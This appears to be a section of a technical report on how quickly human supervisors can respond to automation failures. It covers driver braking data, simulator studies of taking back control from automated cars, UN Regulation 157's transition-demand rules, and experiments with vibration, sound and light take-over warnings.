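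Markkula and colleagues studied that decision in recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. They measured how fast the image of the vehicle ahead was growing relative to its size. A value of 0.2 per second means the image is growing by 20% a second, and the vehicles will collide in about five seconds if neither changes speed.

In 142 of the cases they could analyse, the driver looked back at the road when the growth was already above 0.2 per second. All but one of these drivers began braking within a second, after 0.42 seconds on average. Another 122 drivers were watching the road when the growth reached that level. Of these, 66% braked within the next second, 16% had already braked and 18% took longer. In most cases the brake lights of the vehicle ahead had been on throughout, so the drivers could not have been responding to the lights coming on. Markkula and colleagues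 concluded that drivers respond quickly to the growing image, rather than slowly to an earlier event that researchers chose as the start of the hazard.

The recordings leave out drivers who reacted early enough to avoid even a near-crash, so they may exaggerate how long people usually wait. It is also unclear whether the result applies to a stopped car on a motorway. Markkula and colleagues found a similar dividing line at 0.02 radians per second. For a car 1.75 metres wide, the image reaches both this value and 0.2 per second when the gap is about 17 metres and closing at 3.5 metres per second. But when a driver approaches a stopped car at 75 mph, the image reaches 0.2 per second at 168 metres, before most people could judge the closing speed, and does not reach 0.02 radians per second until 54 metres, when it is too late to stop.

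Hazard lights can show a driver that a vehicle has stopped while it is still too far away for its image to grow noticeably. In the earlier motorway example, the driver noticed a van at 165 metres. If the van was 2 metres wide, the growth of its image would have become visible only at about 141 metres, so the driver must have used another cue, such as its hazard lights. *Incandescent Bulb and LED Brake Lights* (2020) cites research in which flashing brake and hazard lights shortened braking responses by 0.14 to 0.62 seconds. At 75 mph, a car travels 5 to 21 metres in that time.

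Another car's sudden swerve can also give a driver an early clue, before the driver can see what the car is avoiding. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes an approach that times a driver's response from the first surprising evidence of a conflict, after which the driver gradually gathers more evidence of the need to respond. A swerve may provide that first evidence, but an ordinary lane change looks much the same at first. The swerving car may also have been hiding the obstacle. If it reveals a stopped car 100 metres away, a driver at 75 mph can see the gap closing at once but has only 1.3 seconds to start full braking.

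### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Braking is a simple response, but supervisors often have to interpret much more information before they act. Zheng and Meister estimate that people do such deliberate work at about 10 bits per second. They calculate the rate from the number of different outcomes a person could produce in a given time, ignoring variations that do not affect the task.

An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit of information, so the typist transmits about 10 bits per second. Typing slows down sharply when the typist has to copy random characters, which carry more information.

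Finger speed does not seem to set the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second.

The same method gives about 10 bits per second for elite players of the computer game StarCraft and about 5 for people memorising binary digits. It gives 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister calculate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, far more than any of these rates.

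The result also depends on what researchers count as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key adds information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not. Speech carries about 39 bits per second if researchers analyse its sounds, but about 13 if they analyse its words, according to *What Needs to be Known* (2025).

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports their view that this control accounts for most of the information a person processes. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a far higher rate, but called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Both kinds of processing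 matter in driving, since an experienced driver makes small steering corrections without thinking but has to judge deliberately whether the car has detected a stationary van.

The estimate of 10 bits per second cannot predict reaction times. Deciding whether to brake involves at most one bit, which would take a tenth of a second at that rate, yet drivers often need more than a second. The estimate is more useful for judging how much material a person can check. Zheng and Meister point out that engineers designed roads for people who process information at this rate. The output of AI agents is not designed around that limit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At that speed, a developer needs more than four minutes to read 1,000 words of an agent's output, even if the agent produced them in seconds.

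### When a supervisor has enough time

These measurements lead to a general condition for useful supervision:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget

The time budget already allows for the time the machine needs to respond. In the example of the stopped car, the budget is 2.5 seconds from when the driver can first see the gap closing. A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds, Green's figure for a surprise, can stop with a second to spare. A driver who glances away for two seconds at that moment has half a second left to react, which is less than people typically need even for a signal they expect.

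A response that misses the deadline can still reduce the harm. If that driver brakes fully one second after looking back, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 42 mph instead of 75. Some harms, though, either happen in full or not at all, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

The time available must be long enough for slower supervisors as well as the average one. If people take 1.5 seconds on average and have 1.6 seconds to respond, many will be too late. In a silent failure, the person may never notice the problem. A warning mainly shortens the time it takes to notice.

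Designers can sometimes give people more time to respond, for example by making a car slow down sooner or an agent wait before it deletes a file. If software acts within thousandths of a second, as in automated trading, no person can step in between one action and the next.

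## Driving-simulator experiments on taking back control

Taking back control of a car involves more than the simple responses measured in the laboratory. The driver may have to put down a phone, look up, find out what is happening and choose between steering and braking. Researchers mostly study this in driving simulators.

### A typical experiment

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, studied how much warning a driver who is not watching the road needs to take back control. They used a BMW simulator, a complete car on a moving platform with a 180-degree view of a three-lane motorway. The 32 participants in the main experiment all worked for BMW, and their average age was under 28.

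Participants first practised driving by hand, switching the automation on and off, and recognising a take-over request. In the test drive, the car drove itself at up to 120 km/h and overtook slower vehicles. The researchers told participants that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless they received a take-over request. Participants were also given a visual task in 30-second bursts on a tablet or a screen in the centre console, with a graph of their score to keep them interested.

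After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel as a request to take back control. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane, revealing a crash that blocked the right-hand lane. The driver could stop or steer into the middle lane, which had room for the car. Half the participants received the request five seconds before the car would reach the crash, and the other half seven seconds before. For comparison, a separate group drove the same route by hand, with no warning sound.

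Gold and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, count the time budget up to the collision itself, not to the last moment to brake. At 120 km/h, a car braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, as assumed in the motorway example, needs 74 metres to stop. A driver who only brakes therefore has 2.8 seconds of a five-second budget before braking must start, or 4.8 seconds of a seven-second budget.

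Drivers make small movements of the controls by accident or to keep the car straight, so the researchers counted a response as deliberate only once the driver turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way down. Many later experiments use the same limits. The researchers also recorded where drivers looked and how hard they braked and cornered. High acceleration in any direction brings the tyres closer to losing their grip.

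| Average result | 5 seconds' warning | 7 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

With five seconds' warning, the average driver who braked did so about 0.7 seconds before the last moment. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists the average time to the first braking or steering action as 2.10 seconds with five seconds' warning and 2.89 seconds with seven. Drivers therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting and had 1.2 more for the manoeuvre.

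The quick responses were often poor. Some drivers in the five-second group stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder when they didn't need to. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder to check the blind spot. It was always empty, but drivers in either group could have hit a car if one had been there.

Extra time did not fully make up for having looked away. Drivers who had seven seconds' warning to take back control had more time left after their first action than manual drivers who saw the crash with five seconds to go, but the warned drivers still braked or cornered about twice as hard.

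After exclusions, the researchers analysed only 28 people who had used the automation and 13 who had driven by hand. Peak acceleration differed statistically significantly between automated and manual driving, but not between the five-second and seven-second groups. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that being out of the loop makes take-overs rougher, and weaker evidence that seven seconds is safer than five.

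### Take-over times across 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of take-over time, with 4,556 participants in total. Only five of the studies used a real car. The 129 studies gave 520 average take-over times, one for each group or condition, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Their standard deviation, 1.45 seconds, measures variation between conditions, and individual drivers vary as well. Participants in one experiment braked after 0.87 seconds on average because they only had to respond to a red stop sign. The longest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers didn't need to hurry.

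Zhang and colleagues used three methods to find out what makes take-overs slower. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as driving with and without a handheld device. This isolated the effect of one change, but each comparison used only 4 to 17 studies. Second, they correlated take-over times with conditions across all the studies. This used far more data but mixed effects, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that used both kinds of comparison and allowed for differences between studies.

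| Change in conditions | Effect within studies | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Having to allow for other traffic | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | Not estimated |

The effect of urgency fits Summala's argument that people do not always brake as soon as they can. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seating position before they take over. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which the median driver took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take over without time pressure, depending on the side task. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* reports a similar pattern among 26 drivers who read a newspaper or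 monitored the car before non-urgent take-overs. A driver who takes over slowly may therefore simply have seen no reason to rush.

Side tasks delay taking back control mainly when they occupy the hands. Someone holding a tablet has to put it down before steering, and Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms to the controls took longer than noticing and processing the request. The two estimates of the delay from holding a device differ by more than a factor of two, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Listening tasks and mentally demanding tasks had no clear effect on take-over time. Having the eyes closed before the request added 1.19 seconds compared with staying alert, but at most five studies tested this.

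Practice makes drivers about a second faster at taking back control, so the overall average may understate how long an unpractised driver needs. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove in several conditions, which means many of the results come from participants who had already taken over at least once and expected to do so again. The owner of a reliable Level 3 car, by contrast, might go weeks without a request to take over.

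Age made no consistent difference to how quickly drivers took back control, even in studies that compared people aged about 20 and 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may drive more cautiously and become less absorbed in a side task. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. In another, with an urgent obstacle and no side task, older drivers took 2.41 seconds in light traffic and younger ones 2.58. Urgency may explain why the results differ, since older drivers who would normally take their time can still act quickly when they have to.

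The studies contain little evidence about silent failures, because the car issued a take-over request in 486 of the 520 conditions. In experiments that compared responses with and without a request, drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster on average when they received one. This difference probably understates the value of a request, because researchers usually calculate the average only from drivers who responded, which leaves out those who never noticed the problem.

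### Why the studies disagree

More recent experiments do not always find that drivers use extra time. The table shows some of the results collected by Liang and colleagues.

| Experiment | Time budgets tested | Average take-over times |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Feng (2017) | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s |
| Huang and Pitts (2022) | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
| Shahini and colleagues (2023) | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
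| Wu and colleagues (2024) | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

In all four experiments, take-over time grew much less than the time budget, if it grew at all. With 15 seconds available, Wu's participants still acted after about three. A pooled analysis of 51 studies found that take-over times were only 1.8% longer for each extra second of budget, or about 0.05 seconds at the average take-over time of 2.7 seconds. The increase was larger in Gold's experiment, at about 0.4 seconds for each extra second of budget.

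The same 51-study analysis also contradicts Zhang and colleagues on urgency and traffic. Take-over times were longer when requests were urgent and shorter in heavier traffic, by about 11% for each step up in traffic. Drivers may take over faster in traffic because they pay more attention when the road is busy. But the analysis compares different studies, so it cannot easily separate the effect of traffic from other differences between them.

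Experiments that change only the traffic are more convincing. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues describe, young drivers with no side task took 2.58 seconds to take back control in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. When an obstacle blocks the lane, heavier traffic is more likely to slow drivers than to speed them up, because they have to find a gap before changing lanes.

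Researchers stop timing a takeover at different moments. Some stop when the driver touches the steering wheel or presses a button, and others wait for deliberate steering or braking. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready barely changed between situations. They suggest that this movement is largely a reflex, which would make it a poor sign that the driver understands what is happening.

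### Fast take-overs and safe ones

A fast take-over often means that the situation was dangerous. In the 51-study analysis, shorter take-over times were associated with harder braking and cornering, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. A sudden obstacle both forces people to act quickly and makes a crash more likely, so acting quickly did not necessarily cause those crashes. Short take-over times therefore do not show that a manufacturer's system is safe.

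Researchers have not agreed on a better measure. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a take-over went, including sideways acceleration, heart rate and questionnaires about comfort. These indicators can conflict. If researchers judge safety by how close the car came to a collision, in seconds, a driver who brakes as hard as possible will score well, but may alarm the passengers and leave the car behind too little room to stop.

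The choice of measure affects how much time researchers recommend. Liang and colleagues list experiments that suggest time budgets of five to 15 seconds. One study that aimed for safe and efficient take-overs recommended ten seconds. Another asked older people how they felt, and they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Some researchers have looked instead at the time left after the driver's first action. In a 2021 experiment cited by Liang and colleagues, drivers needed at least four seconds at that point to keep collisions below a preset limit. Adding this to the average take-over time of 2.72 seconds gives 6.7 seconds, close to the seven-second budget used in many experiments. But slower drivers would need more time. In an experiment with a ten-second budget, take-over times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds, so the slowest driver had only 3.3 seconds left.

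Liang and colleagues propose that cars should adapt the time budget to the driver by estimating how long that person needs to take over in the situation, then adding a buffer for the manoeuvre. In the experiments they reviewed, the recommended budget exceeded the take-over time by six seconds on average. They also argue that warning the driver too early can be harmful, because a driver who sees no problem may dismiss the request as a false alarm. Their curve relating the budget to the outcome is a hypothesis, and they call for experiments to measure it.

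Such a system would work best for events the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit. If an obstacle appears at the limit of the car's sensors, the car cannot warn earlier for a driver who is slow to take over. It could give that driver more time by travelling at a lower speed throughout the trip, or by braking as soon as it detects the obstacle.

### How long control takes to settle

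Most take-over experiments concentrate on the first few seconds. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, followed drivers for a full minute. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway at the University of Leeds. The automation kept the car in its lane at about 70 mph. It switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road ahead for ten seconds. Each time, the driver had to steer and control the speed for one minute before the automation came back on.

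For the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. The number of corrections then rose sharply, as did the car's side-to-side movement. Both settled only about 35 to 40 seconds after the switch-off, and a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre in that time.

When the automation switched off because drivers were looking away from the road, their gaze also took time to settle. They needed 15 to 20 seconds to concentrate on the road ahead, and then their gaze wandered again until about 40 seconds after the switch-off. When the automation switched off at regular intervals, drivers looked at the road more steadily from the start. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect to. But the drivers who could not predict the switch-off had also been looking away, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of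 surprise from the effect of distraction.

The results do not show that every take-over needs 40 seconds' warning. These drivers had no obstacle to avoid when control switched, and on gentle curves they may have seen little reason to correct their steering at first. Gold's participants steered around a crash in far less time, though their steering was rough. The danger is a second problem during the first half-minute, when a driver who appears to be back in control is still steering unevenly and looking around.

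### UN Regulation 157

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers "automated lane keeping systems". It took effect in January 2021. The UN treaty record (United Nations, 2020) lists 57 parties. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h in a single lane. *ALKS*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, explains that this made them mainly traffic-jam assistants. Since 2023 the rule has allowed lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h. The systems may be used only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

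The regulation calls a take-over request a "transition demand". It sets out what the car must do if the driver does not respond:

| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual signal and add a sound, a vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
| By 4 s | Strengthen the warning and include a signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop |

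The car must keep driving during the request for the driver to take back control. When it begins to stop, it switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may stop in its lane or move to a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. Any system that works above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there.

If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. This does not guarantee the driver ten seconds' notice of every hazard. For an event known in advance, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the normal braking limit, so it must issue the request at least 524 metres before a motorway exit. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a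 load falling from a lorry, the car only has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

Two groups of older drivers in the review by Liang and colleagues give a rough idea of how many people would respond in time. One group had been reading, faced no emergency and took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. The other had been talking on the phone, faced an urgent obstacle in heavy traffic and took 3.56 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Take-over times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If they follow a log-normal curve, a common model for such data, the estimates are:

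| Share of drivers who first act later than | Reading, no emergency | Phone call, urgent obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s, when the warning must become stronger | 50% | 30% |
| 6 s, which leaves less than 4 s of the ten | 16% | 3% |
| 10 s, when the car may begin to stop | 1.2% | 0.02% |

Ten seconds is therefore enough for nearly all of these drivers to do something. It leaves less margin if they also need four seconds to complete a manoeuvre, as in the 2021 experiment. Some of the readers were probably slow because nothing was urgent, and a stronger warning would hurry them. But experiments usually leave out people who never respond, and few include drivers who are asleep or ill. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget, because crashes may result from extremely slow responses that such data cannot capture.

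The regulation makes the car responsible for avoiding a collision, even when the driver is among the slowest to take over. While active, the system must be able to stop the car behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. In Gold's five-second scenario, a car that began braking at once would need to decelerate at only 3.3 metres per second squared to stop in time. A car that meets the regulation should do this whether or not the driver looks up. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary.

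This protection is weaker in a severe failure of the car or the automation. The car may then begin to stop without waiting ten seconds, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the system may no longer meet all its requirements. Rules about requests also cannot help in a silent failure, when the system issues no request. The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand over control, but if the system overlooks an obstacle, a driver who is reading will not notice it either.

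The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It must detect at least two signs of this, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, within the past 30 seconds. If it does not, it gives a warning and, after at most 15 seconds, a take-over request. If the driver is asleep and the car uses all of this time, it will begin stopping at least 55 seconds after the last signs that the driver was available.

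Some of the regulation's other requirements fit the experimental results well. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must suspend films and other activities on its own screens, but it cannot stop the driver from using a phone or reading a book. The driver can take over by holding the wheel once the car confirms that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Merat's results suggest that a driver can meet that condition and still need half a minute to steer steadily. The regulation allows the car to reduce its steering support gradually after the hand-over, which could help the driver steer but would not make them aware of what the surrounding traffic is doing.

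### Level 3 in late 2026

Few drivers can use a Level 3 system now, since BMW is withdrawing its system and other manufacturers plan to launch theirs in 2027 and 2028. Regulators still approve such systems. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) describes them as letting British drivers "safely hand over control to the vehicle". The objection to Level 3 is that drivers also have to take control back, and nobody can stop watching the road and still be ready for an emergency. The simulator results support this objection if the driver has only a few seconds to respond and the car depends on that response. Manufacturers can answer that a car approved under Regulation 157 has to brake for obstacles and stop by itself if nobody responds. But a car that can do this reliably is close to Level 4 and needs much of the same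 expensive equipment, yet someone in the driver's seat still has to stay awake.

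## Experiments on vibration, sound and steering-force warnings

UN Regulation 157 requires a moving Level 3 car to add a signal the driver can feel if a take-over request goes unanswered. A driver who is reading may miss a light on the instrument panel, and one who is playing music may miss a tone, but either may still feel the seat vibrate. Vibration can be used to alert a driver, indicate left or right, or give information about the traffic before anything goes wrong. In experiments, it works about as well as sound for alerting drivers, but they often misread its direction or fail to notice it.

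### Why and how to warn through the skin

The main argument for using touch comes from Wickens's multiple resource theory, which holds that two tasks interfere less when they use different senses. Reading occupies the eyes and a phone call occupies the ears, so a *vibrotactile warning*, which is a vibration on the skin, should be noticeable during either. But tasks that use different senses can still interfere if they require the same kind of thinking, as when a person reads a book while listening to the news and does both badly. A simple buzz should therefore interrupt a reader easily, but a code of long and short buzzes might be harder to work out.

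Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, lists experiments with vibrating motors in seats, seat belts, steering wheels and pedals, and in devices worn on the wrist, upper arm and waist. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have used a vibrating steering wheel to warn drivers who drift out of their lane, while Citroën and Chevrolet have used a vibrating seat. The seat suits take-over requests better, because a driver who is not steering may not be touching the wheel. An accelerator pedal can push back against the foot as the gap to the car ahead shrinks, but the driver feels this only with a foot on the pedal. A watch, if the driver wears one, stays in contact even when the driver leans forward out of the seat.

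Designers can vary a vibration's strength, frequency, timing and location. They can also make it seem to move across the skin by switching on neighbouring motors in turn. The survey *Vibrotactile displays* reports a consensus that location and timing convey information better than strength and frequency.

People can learn a small set of rhythms quickly. Pandey trained 14 students for ten minutes on seven patterns, played by two small vibrating devices on the upper arm. The students then named the patterns while playing a phone game. They got about 80% right with the version of the device that Pandey later used in a driving experiment, compared with the 14% expected from guessing. An error rate of about one in five is too high for a signal that tells a driver what to do in an emergency.

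### Vibration, sound and light as alarms

If vibration warnings work because the driver isn't already using touch for something else, they should work equally well during a phone call and during reading, while beeps should work less well during the call and lights less well during reading. Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter tested this with 101 people in a driving simulator (*Driver response times to auditory, visual, and tactile take-over requests*, 2017). While the car drove itself at 120 km/h, some participants watched a television comedy, some read newspaper articles, and others played a guessing game over a hands-free call. Each participant received six take-over requests, two each by flashing lights, beeps and seat vibrations. The researchers placed the lights where participants were likely to be looking.

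| Average time after the request | Light | Sound | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road (reading and video only) | 1.94 s | 1.57 s | 1.44 s |
| First small steering movement | 2.29 s | 1.54 s | 1.47 s |
| First deliberate steering (2 degrees) | 5.93 s | 5.29 s | 5.48 s |

Drivers first moved the wheel about 0.8 seconds sooner after a vibration or a beep than after a light, with no significant difference between the vibration and the beep. The time drivers took to steer deliberately did not differ significantly among the three signals. Every event was more than ten seconds away, so drivers who noticed the request sooner had no reason to finish responding sooner.

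Beeps worked as well during the phone call as during reading, so the predicted clash between the signal and the side task did not appear. This is evidence against the strongest claim for touch, but it is not conclusive, because the beeps were loud (81 decibels) and the call was an undemanding game. Petermeijer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers who were busy listening responded faster to vibration than to sound. Vibration's clearer advantage was that participants found it more pleasant. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated vibration 0.80, light 0.42 and sound 0.03.

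The wider literature also favours sound and vibration over light alone. In the meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner with either of them than with a purely visual request, but each figure came from five studies or fewer. Their statistical model gives smaller effects. For an urgent request to a driver doing a visual task with free hands, it predicts these averages:

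| Signals in the request | Predicted take-over time |
|---|---|
| No sound or vibration | 2.66 s |
| Sound | 2.15 s |
| Sound and vibration | 1.80 s |

Combining signals usually helps a little. In *Take-over again*, Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017) gave 24 people beeps, seat vibrations or both, seven seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle. Drivers touched the wheel after 1.92 seconds on average with vibration alone, 1.83 with sound alone and 1.67 with both. Only the difference between vibration alone and the combination was statistically significant. Nobody hit the stationary vehicle, and the type of signal made no significant difference to when drivers braked or finished changing lanes.

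A car braking at 8 metres per second squared loses about 7 km/h in a quarter of a second, so responding that much sooner could make a collision less severe. But adding signals does not always make drivers respond faster. Petermeijer and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which drivers braked 0.4 seconds later when a vibrating seat and a pulse of the brakes accompanied a light and a sound than with the light and sound alone. One explanation is that drivers perceive signals that differ in timing or meaning as separate messages and have to work out each one.

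Zhang and colleagues concluded that the choice of signal matters less than whether drivers have enough time, have practised and have their hands free. They recommended putting more effort into preparing drivers than into inventing new kinds of takeover request. Their advice is sound for cars that already use a tone or a vibration, but manufacturers should first add one of these to cars that rely on a light alone.

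### Whether drivers steer where the signal points

A vibration on one side of the seat could save time by showing the driver which way to steer. Petermeijer, Cieler and de Winter (2017), in *Comparing spatially static and dynamic vibrotactile take-over requests in the driver seat*, tested how reliably people follow such a signal. They fitted a simulator seat with 48 motors, half in the back and half in the bottom. A static signal pulsed on the left or right side of the seat, while a moving signal swept from one side to the other.

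The researchers told 18 drivers to change lanes towards the side that vibrated, or towards the side the vibration was moving to. The car was travelling at 120 km/h, and the signal came about seven seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle. The lanes on both sides were empty. Participants had no other task in one drive, and in another they listened to a series of digits and repeated the one they had heard two places earlier. Before driving, they had sat in the seat and reported the direction of each signal.

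| Correct responses | Static signal | Moving signal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the direction, without driving | 94% | 89% |
| Changing lanes after automated driving | 87% | 79% |
| Changing lanes after automated driving with the digit task | 81% | 74% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, because there were so few drivers and they varied widely. The error rates are still a serious problem. With the moving signal and the digit task, drivers went the wrong way in 19 of 72 take-overs. In traffic, they might have steered into another car.

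Movement did not make the direction clearer, although the researchers had expected it to, and drivers began steering about 0.2 seconds later than with the static signal. A vibration that moves to the left starts on the right, so for the first 0.2 seconds it feels much like a static signal on the right. It is also weaker at first because it starts with half as many motors. Earlier experiments had found faster responses to vibrations that moved towards the body, but those participants only had to brake and could respond before they knew the direction.

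Drivers who don't know that a signal has a direction seem to ignore it. In the experiment with beeps and vibrations, Petermeijer and colleagues sent some signals from the left, some from the right and some from both sides, without telling the participants. Drivers passed the stationary vehicle on the right in 13 of 126 take-overs when the signal came from the right, and in 10 of 126 when it came from the left. In both cases, nearly everyone passed on the left, as German motorway rules require. Most participants said afterwards that they had not noticed any direction.

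Even a driver who notices which side a warning comes from may not know whether a buzz on the left means "steer left" or "danger on the left". In simple laboratory tasks, people respond faster towards a signal than away from it, but several experiments have found the opposite in realistic driving scenes where the driver can see the danger. Most lane-departure warnings are also designed for the driver to steer away from the signal. If the same car's take-over warnings meant "steer towards the signal", the same buzz would have two opposite meanings.

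According to Zhang and colleagues, directional takeover requests do not make people take over faster on average, though they could still help drivers choose a better manoeuvre. Arrows and words are probably safer than vibration for that purpose. Petermeijer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people identified the direction of a vibration on the thigh 74% of the time. Adding light and sound raised this to 95%, and a visual signal alone reached 99%. However, those participants were not also watching a road, so drivers might do worse with an arrow on a screen.

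### Keeping the driver informed before an alarm

A driver who receives a take-over request may know nothing about the surrounding traffic. A vibrating seat could convey some of that information earlier, while the driver is still reading or watching a film. Telpaz and colleagues tested this with a seat that vibrated to show where vehicles were approaching from behind. Pandey describes two reports of their work, from 2015 and 2017. Drivers with the seat responded faster and more efficiently when they had to change lanes immediately after taking over. They also looked at their mirrors more often, and in a more systematic order, straight after the request.

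The mirror checks are the more interesting result because most drivers who changed lanes in a hurry in Gold's experiment did not check the blind spot. A driver who feels a vibration that signals a car approaching on the left has a reason to look there before moving over. The vibration also avoids the ambiguity of a steering instruction, because it only indicates where something is and leaves the decision to the driver.

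Pandey tested whether vibration could also be used to tell people what lies ahead. The experiment used the five patterns students had recognised best, each standing for a different event: a crash, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road or a closed road. The 134 students in the analysis played a phone game while a simulated Level 4 car drove for 16 minutes. Half wore the device on the upper arm and had 15 minutes of training and testing on the patterns. The others spent ten minutes memorising the list of events.

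| Average result | With vibration | Without vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Events identified, out of five | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Times the person looked up at the road | 36 | 134 |

The two groups played the game equally well, and those who felt the vibrations did not find them disruptive. The vibration came 25 seconds before the event, and the screen went blank five seconds later, so these students had to rely mainly on what they had felt. The other group could watch the road until a second before the car reacted, but identified fewer events. The vibrations did not significantly improve students' identification of roadworks, whose pattern used the same short pulse as the one for an animal.

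Nobody in this experiment had to take over, so it shows that people can learn about the road from vibrations on their skin, but not that this makes them drive better. The fall in glances is harmless in a Level 4 car but could be dangerous in a Level 2 car. A Level 2 driver who looks up a quarter as often will miss more of the hazards that the car has not detected and so cannot signal by vibration. These vibrations help with events the system detects, but they may make the failures it does not detect worse.

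The same approach might help people who monitor vehicles remotely. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car or drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles approached from 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, arriving in just over three seconds. Participants monitored the hazards through camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side of each hazard, or both.

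Participants rated their situation awareness higher with the vest, with or without the cameras, than with the cameras alone, and they did not report a higher workload. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these self-ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. When the screens were blank, participants wearing the vest had only a few vibrations to follow, so the task may have felt easier. Participants only watched and reported, so the experiment did not test whether the vest would help them intervene.

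### Matching the warning to the driver

Vibration is especially useful for drivers who cannot rely on hearing a tone. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) reports a simulator test of takeover requests without sound on 40 people. None reported hearing loss, but the researchers simulated it for half of them with earplugs and headphones that played white noise.

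In each of three drives, the car approached six sets of roadworks at 60 mph. It used an icon on the screen, a vibration in the seat back, or both to ask the driver to take over. The content of the request also changed between drives. It was a plain alarm, an instruction to move left or right, or information about which side another car was approaching from.

Drivers began to steer after 2.13 seconds on average with both the icon and vibration, 2.50 with the icon alone and 2.55 with vibration alone. They were slowest, at 2.94 seconds, when an instruction was given only by vibration. This agrees with the earlier evidence that people find it hard to turn a pattern on the skin into a steering decision.

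Drivers reacted soonest when the request was a plain alarm through both senses, but they also braked or cornered hardest. Their peak acceleration averaged 9.1 metres per second squared, which is close to full braking on a dry road. The average fell to 7.6 when the same two signals indicated where the other car was. Chu and colleagues suggest using a plain alarm when only seconds are available and giving more information when the driver has time to use it.

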